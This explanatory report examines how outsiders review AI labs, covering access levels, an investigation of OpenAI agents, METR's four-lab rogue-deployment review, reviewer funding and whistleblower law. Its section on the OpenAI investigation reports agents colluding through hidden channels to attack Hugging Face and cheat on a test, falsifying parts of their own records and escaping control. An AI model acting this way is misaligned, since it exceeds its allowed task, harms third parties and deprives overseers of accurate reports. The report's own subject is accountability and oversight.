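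Reviewers can check some claims only from inside the company. A lab may say that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent, but its records cannot prove this because they don't include what the monitoring missed. To test the claim, someone has to try to get past the monitoring. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

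A reviewer who works inside the company for months may also come across things nobody thought to ask about, as employees and industry regulators did in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues. Other outside reviewers don't have a similar opportunity.

### Time, information and what a reviewer can conclude

Reviewers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and find the obvious problems, but they can rarely design a new test or repeat one that went wrong. A longer period takes more of the lab's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during testing that the lab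 ends up selling a different version from the one tested.

The information that comes with the model varies just as much. A lab can share full transcripts of its internal tests, describe only its methods and sample sizes, or just answer yes or no. In one case, OpenAI gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. A reviewer who has to rely on such a statement can't tell from it whether either set of results is reliable.

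One kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A reviewer with a week to spare cannot read a thousand pages, and someone who reads them all may still miss a hidden behaviour that only the model's internal signals would reveal. Charnock and colleagues therefore combine model access and information into three levels:

- **AL1:** black-box access with minimal information.
- **AL2:** grey-box access with substantial information.
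- **AL3:** white-box access with comprehensive information.

They propose using these levels to interpret the EU code, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update, and AL3 a model far more capable than the one before.

Brundage and colleagues grade reviews by how much a reader must still take on trust. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the reviewer examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company says. In January 2026 they called this the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading labs, the reviewer sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. Only at AAL-4 could reviewers rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues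 consider both AAL-3 and AAL-4 unachievable with present techniques.

The two scales can give different results, because reviewers with complete white-box access to a model could reach AL3 and still not know whether the lab's staff follow its safety policy.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, gives their findings and the terms they worked under.

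The three investigators worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how far they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The company could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could outline their scope and terms.

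Unlike Hugging Face, which had only its own logs, the investigators could read the agents' private reasoning and their messages to each other. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they took part because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test and because they tended to help other agents.

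About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test. The test's makers estimate that the required method cannot work on 30% to 40% of the target programs. The investigators concluded that an impossible task drives agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test, though OpenAI chose to run it.

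Anyone who reviews a company's files has to worry about which files the company handed over. OpenAI first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators had planned a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data. On the third visit, it supplied an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300.

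The investigators then tested whether the set was complete by taking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because most transcripts had small pieces missing, they estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the board's activity. A reader therefore has to trust OpenAI's copy of the message board, but not its choice of transcripts. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered that copy much, but could not rule it out.

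Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the three investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The model's reports ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators took some time to notice. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they should have. The investigators could not rule out that it had deceived them. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, in what looked like small and obvious experiments.

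The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted. They also could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. They could study what the model had done, but could not test how it would behave in other conditions.

### What the seven questions left out

All seven questions were about the agents and the test, not what OpenAI's staff had known or how they had responded. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded agents' use of message boards in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's systems, which continued after July 13. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before it was published, and checking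 its claims was not part of their job.

The scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. Nine days after the investigators published, Reuters first reported the German wiki incident. If its sources were right about when OpenAI officials learned of the incident, the company may have known about it during the investigation, and the agreed questions gave OpenAI no reason to mention it. A question about similar incidents would have forced OpenAI to disclose it, decline to answer or mislead its reviewers.

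Some critics would not call the investigation independent, because OpenAI had chosen the dates, supplied the evidence, approved the questions and kept the right to redact, and it could decline to invite the same people next time. They argued that the company got credit for an outside investigation without taking the risk of one. Some of these critics want something like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's consent.

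Wijk and colleagues had defended the arrangement in their report, writing that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while the company is still working out what happened, and that the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They praised the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed as forthcoming.

There is little sign that OpenAI distorted the findings. They were unflattering, and the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. One redaction it noted removed context about how the internal model was trained and used. The critics have a stronger case about the choice of questions, because the topics on which OpenAI's managers had the most to lose were excluded. The report therefore provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about whether the company acted responsibly.

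### Four labs and the silent exit

A few months earlier, METR had tried a broader review. Most evaluations examine one model around the time of its release, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at how four companies used AI internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

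METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR said in a progress report that its broad and deep access had let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed (METR, 2026).

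The companies could not veto the report, though METR says some earlier arrangements required their approval. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent each company a draft as a courtesy and made minor changes in response to comments.

The rules on withdrawal and redaction were looser than this suggests. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project for any reason, and METR would not disclose its departure. Readers therefore can't tell from a list of participants whether another company joined and then dropped out. The company with the worst results would have the most to gain from leaving, so withdrawals could make the industry look safer than it is, even if everything in the report is true. Participants could also redact or anonymise any non-public information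 about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting details were left out without a note.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, though a careful reviewer might have done so anyway. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and readers could not learn from the report which of the four labs was least safe. METR called for clearer standards on disclosure in future assessments.

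### Why labs limit access

Labs have real security reasons to limit what reviewers see. Charnock and colleagues note that a reviewer who learns how a safety filter works also learns how to beat it, and that a leak of the reviewer's notes would help attackers. A model's word probabilities make testing more precise but can also reveal its size and design. A reviewer who works with several labs may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Labs must also find staff to supervise reviewers, and the people who know enough to do it are usually busy.

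Attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

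These dangers are more a reason to be careful about how reviewers see material than a reason to withhold it. A lab can have reviewers work on its premises, give them accounts that expire, log what they open, and keep the model on its own servers. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, prospective buyers, and hired hackers under controlled terms.

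Confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit what reviewers publish. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions from the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone who fears a race between labs may see that as a safety measure, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell which reason decided any particular redaction. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing.

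Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks a verdict from a trusted reviewer is not enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI labs is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Labs also rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because accountants broadly agree on what accurate accounts look like. Without such agreement, an AI evaluator's opinion rests on personal judgment, and other researchers need the evidence to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues have more faith in confidential audits, but they too say auditors need meaningful standards. Until those exist, the case for publishing evidence is strong even when the reviewer has seen everything.

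### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like that of its employees. On September 12, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

On September 29 the White House obtained a broader but vaguer commitment, a voluntary accord signed by President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Financial auditors report to a board committee too, but listed companies must also publish the auditor's opinion.

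Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The article describes the accord's requirements for outside assessment as broad. An auditor might satisfy them either by reading a few policies or by searching the company's records. The accord raised the possibility of turning its steps into law later.

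Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

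The change is considerable. Jurkovic and colleagues published their METR review five days after the announcement, but they had worked under older terms. They based the review on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked it. Even without a veto, a company may still be able to redact much of a report's evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through the published terms:

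- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
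- **Transluce** is the fourth assessor.

METR's terms are better in one respect than those of August, when OpenAI had to agree to each question in advance. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

The terms for talking to employees are much tighter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from a conversation unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This keeps rumors out of a public report, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors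 must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. Such an employee could not tell them about a skipped test without the company's knowledge.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, whose group had traced the agents on the German wiki, told NPR that none of the assessors can read staff messages on Slack. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they fall short of Altman's pledge.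 On the published terms he is right, because an ordinary employee, unlike an assessor, can talk to any colleague without asking the company first.

All these arrangements depend on the lab's consent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a lab could not respond to an unwelcome finding by choosing a different evaluator next time. The draft has one Republican backer, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

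## Who pays the reviewers, and does it bias them?

A company that chooses and pays its own reviewer can replace one who finds too much. The best evidence on how far this distorts reviews is a field experiment in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers changed the way factories got their pollution auditors and then checked the auditors' reports.

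### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory hired a private firm, whose staff visited for a day in each of three seasons, measured what came out of its chimneys and drains, and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

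Before the study began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Judging by the prices, many auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

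- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineering colleges back, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

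Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories still under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. For soot and dust, the auditors had reported 73% of these factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory complying.

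Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to roughly five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The new system also led factories to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, which risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten.

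Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and re-checks do little to offset that. If nobody re-checks the work, an assigned auditor can take a bribe. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the audit, the auditor has a reason to skip measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

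### Would it help if investors paid?

Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and a generous rating lets the companies borrow more cheaply. Having investors pay instead may not improve the ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with one investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

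The comparison included only one investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, so the result may reflect that agency as much as who pays. It also doesn't mean that fees are harmless. Duflo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which the gap between an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency widened when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most* reports a study with a similar finding.

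Investors have their own preferences about ratings; a bondholder, for instance, may not want a downgrade. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), investors' preferences probably bias the ratings they pay for, although scrutiny from a company's investor base can counteract this.

S&P's record suggests that an agency's concern for its reputation can outweigh the influence of its fee. Enough bonds default for investors to check an agency's ratings against what happened. Reviewers of AI labs can rarely be checked this way, because a lab could release many dangerous models before one caused a catastrophe. A lenient reviewer could keep its good reputation until then.

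### Who pays for reviews of AI labs

Some evaluators take no fee. METR took none for testing Mythos 5.2 or for its investigation with Redwood at OpenAI, although OpenAI provided free use of its model. Free use is a weaker inducement than cash because it cannot pay salaries. But an evaluator whose methods depend on it would have to raise a lot of money, or do less, if the lab withdrew it.

Other organisations sell testing. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some try to break a system or measure it against a standard, some bring in doctors or insurance adjusters to judge how it would perform in their field, and some build platforms on which companies run their own tests. AIUC combines technical standards, audits and insurance, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Testers that depend on repeat business have the same incentive to please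 their customers as Gujarat's auditors and the corporate auditors who lost clients after exposing fraud. Nobody knows whether AI testers give in to it, because nobody has repeated a sample of their work as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Philanthropy pays for many of the nonprofits. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, traces 30% to 40% of all recorded funding for AI safety research to one organisation, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The newsletter's totals are inconsistent, with $336 million given once as the organisation's AI safety grants since 2017 and once as its grants to all causes since 2011. There is little doubt that funding is concentrated, though, since Coefficient Giving has said in a post that the field needs more funders.

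A group with one main donor can lose most of its income suddenly. Redwood's reported revenue dropped from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The drop need not mean that a donor was unhappy, because American nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year they receive it. But it does show how much a group's finances can depend on the timing of one or two funding decisions.

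Some donors also have ties to the labs. The newsletter points out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. It found no evidence that his job there had influenced any grant.

Concern about bias is harder to dismiss for SaferAI, which grades AI companies on their safety practices. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and sits on the company's board as an observer. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its grading method, and Anthropic consistently receives the highest grade.

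That ranking could reflect the grader's bias, or Anthropic could simply have the best practices in a weak field. SaferAI has cut Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts are some evidence against favouritism, but they aren't decisive, because a grader could lower every company's grade and still keep its favourite on top. A second grader with no such ties could settle the question by scoring the same companies on the same criteria.

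An investor in a lab who funds its critics has the opposite interest to a short seller, since a damaging finding costs the investor money. Such ties may soon matter more because Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a promise the newsletter valued at up to $37.8 billion before the company went public. They have named no recipients, but if much of the money goes to AI safety groups, more of Anthropic's critics will be funded by wealth that came from Anthropic. A group that hoped to apply for a grant might then choose other targets without any donor asking it to.

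People also move between the labs and the organizations that review them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Few people learn how frontier models work without spending time in or near a lab, so a rule against hiring former staff would exclude many of the best reviewers. Moves in the other direction are more worrying, because a reviewer who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to be gentle with it. As with the donors, this is grounds for suspicion but doesn't show that any review was biased.

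There is better evidence that dependence on access biases reviewers. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with the labs affected what it published in its four-company review, even though the project avoided the usual conflict over fees. The influence had limits, since METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. But an evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the lab for access, which it needs just as much as money.

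Writers who live on subscriptions don't need fees or access from a lab. But like the rating agency that investors pay, they may favor what their payers want to hear, since subscribers who already distrust the labs presumably enjoy reading that they were right. A newsletter with thousands of small payers can risk annoying any one of them, unlike a watchdog with a single donor, but it is much harder to risk annoying most of them by reporting that a lab's safety claim holds up.

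### Verifiers that the labs would hire

The six AI labs that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Several bills would require outside review by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses and AI developers hire. The scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related version into model legislation. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability. A similar bill failed in California this year, and Virginia is studying the model. Illinois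 lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than the labs do, and that any testing method written into law would soon be out of date. Specialist verifiers could compete to develop better methods, and the government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its work failed. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom says that current transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and compares the new approach to a crash test. An audit of a lab's promises shows only whether the lab kept them, but an IVO would also judge whether they were good enough.

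The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the fullest version, which has two kinds of review. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor each year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer and auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate.

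The IVO would have the right to see unredacted records and interview staff. At least twice a year, it would send reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so a lab could not keep a report from the government. A lab also could not leave quietly, whereas participants in METR's four-company review could. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to validate a finding, and could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

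The rules on money are looser. The section on compliance auditors bans paying by result, but the section on IVOs doesn't. The July text requires the Commerce Department to write rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding, and provides for yearly reports by Congress's audit office on how independent they are. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. Few firms may be willing to take the job without that protection, but it also gives them less to lose from a careless approval.

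Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so it may no longer contain the July clauses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on IVOs, sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs, unlike the SAFE AI Act.

The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their independent verification organizations (IVOs). Its AI Frontiers article *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this gives IVOs a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. Competition, which supporters expect to improve verification methods, could reward whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy.

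Gujarat's old system strongly supports this objection. Its auditors were also chosen and paid by the factories, and held government certificates that the regulator could revoke. With no routine re-checks, the threat of losing a certificate did not stop auditors from misreporting. The July text is better in one respect, because officials could order a re-check, but they would have to decide to do so each time. In Gujarat's new system, auditors knew that someone would repeat one reading in five.

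The institute, known as LawAI, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged the risk would lose money by misjudging it. LawAI points out that insurers benefit directly when their customers take fewer risks, which is why car insurers have used safety training and driving monitors.

But an insurer also needs a way to find out what its customer is doing. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether they have the safeguards they claim. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. The warning concerns businesses that use AI more than the labs that build it, but insuring labs poses a similar problem.

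An insurer could hire a verifier itself, and would want an accurate report because it would be paying the claims. This incentive weakens for the worst disasters, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns and so has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount.

### Other ways to pay

The table compares these proposals, and some others, with the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

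| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Does anyone repeat the work? | What rewards accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund, at a flat rate | Yes, 20% of readings | Higher pay, in the second year |
| IVOs in the July text | The lab | The lab | If an official orders it | The risk of losing a licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The lab chooses the insurer | The lab, through its premium | If the insurer wants it | The insurer's own losses |
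| Levy on all labs | Whoever the rules name | A central fund | Only if the rules add it | Nothing extra |
| Random assignment alone | A random draw | Possibly still the lab | No | Nothing extra |
| Overseer of auditors | The lab | The lab | Yes, if the overseer inspects | Fines and bans for bad work |
| Bounties and prizes | Reviewers choose themselves | Whoever funds the prize | The sponsor checks each claim | Payment for proven faults only |

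A levy would keep the central fund used in Gujarat. The July text already includes a small levy, a fee on large developers to run a federal register of their names and owners. Congress could pay for reviews the same way. A levy that covered the real cost of reviews would also remove the temptation to win work by charging less and testing less. But if each lab could still choose which reviewer received the money, reviewers would still compete to please it.

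Random assignment stops companies from choosing their own reviewers. US Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker once proposed something similar for credit ratings, InvestmentNews reports. Under their plan, a board would have chosen which agency gave certain bonds, such as those backed by mortgages, their first rating. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

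A lottery would be hard to run for AI labs. The Gujarat experiment began with 42 audit firms, whereas only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they specialise in different things. A team may also need months to learn how a lab's systems work, so changing teams often would waste much of that effort. A public body could choose a team from a short list and appoint it for several years. The choice would no longer be random, but the lab still wouldn't be the one making it, which matters more.

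The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a nonprofit body to oversee corporate auditing. It decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Auditors' share of fraud detections rose after the law, although too much else changed at the same time to credit the overseer with the increase. An AI equivalent would fit easily with IVOs, but it would need enough staff to inspect their work, because a verifier that expects no inspection is in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors before the experiment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a related complaint about the July bill.

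Repeating a reviewer's work is also harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, the auditor and the college measured the same chimney with the same technology, so a large, one-sided gap between their readings was hard to explain as honest error. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, so a bonus for matching the second evaluator would reward conformity as much as accuracy.

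Narrower re-checks would still be possible. A second team could rerun some of the tests, read a random sample of the same transcripts, or compare the full evidence with the published summary. These checks would catch a reviewer who skipped work or left out bad results, which is roughly what the colleges caught in Gujarat, but not one who did everything properly and then reached a generous conclusion.

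Bounties and prizes differ most from the Gujarat design. Nobody assigns the reviewers, and they are paid only if they prove that something is wrong. This resembles the qui tam rewards that may have brought more healthcare employees forward. Bounties suit faults that an outsider can demonstrate, such as a way around a model's safeguards, but they wouldn't pay a reviewer who spent three months establishing that a lab's monitoring works. If the lab funds the bounty and judges the entries, reviewers again depend on the lab for payment. An independent prize fund would avoid that, and could also reward people who find contradictions in a system card.

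## What protects insiders who speak to outsiders?

An independent reviewer still depends on employees to mention what nobody wrote down. Even a state government with legal powers can have this problem. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If the allegations are right, the public has heard about only some of these incidents, and people at OpenAI could describe the others.

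Whether insiders can speak to outsiders and keep their jobs depends on what they report, whom they tell and which law applies. American securities law has dealt with these questions for longer than AI law has.

### Protection and rewards in securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes is securities fraud, certain other federal frauds, or a breach of SEC rules. An employee who was reasonably mistaken is still protected. The protection covers only reports made to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate.

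An employee who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win back the job and the lost pay. The rules of proof favour the employee, who only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Journalists are not on the list of recipients. Boeing fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court whose territory includes California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them.

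The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards for whistleblowers. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of what the government collects. Few tips earn an award. In the 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers.

A 2011 SEC rule also bans anyone from impeding a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act even if the agreement never silenced anyone. In 2023 it fined the investment firm D. E. Shaw $10 million over its employment and departure agreements. The rule also applies to private companies, and former OpenAI employees relied on it in 2024 when they complained to the SEC about the company's non-disparagement agreements.

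Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers who face retaliation go straight to court and claim double their lost pay, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Digital Realty, a property company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but before he had told the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does cover internal reports, but Somers had missed its deadline. The ruling gives employees a reason to contact the SEC before telling their managers, although most companies would rather hear about a problem first.

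### Do protection and rewards work?

Employees who sought job protection under Sarbanes-Oxley rarely won in the law's first three years. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from that period and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% on appeal. Some of the complaints were presumably weak, but Moberly also found that officials rejected many of them on narrow legal grounds, such as which companies the law covered. Consistent with this, the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had led more employees to come forward.

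The evidence for rewards is better. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the provision reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies where the rewards were new, relative to companies where it changed less. Dodd-Frank applied to the whole country at once, so they drew the comparison group from companies whose shares were owned by the pension funds of states that already rewarded people for exposing fraud against the state. Fraud at these companies could cost the state money, so their employees might already have had a claim to a reward.

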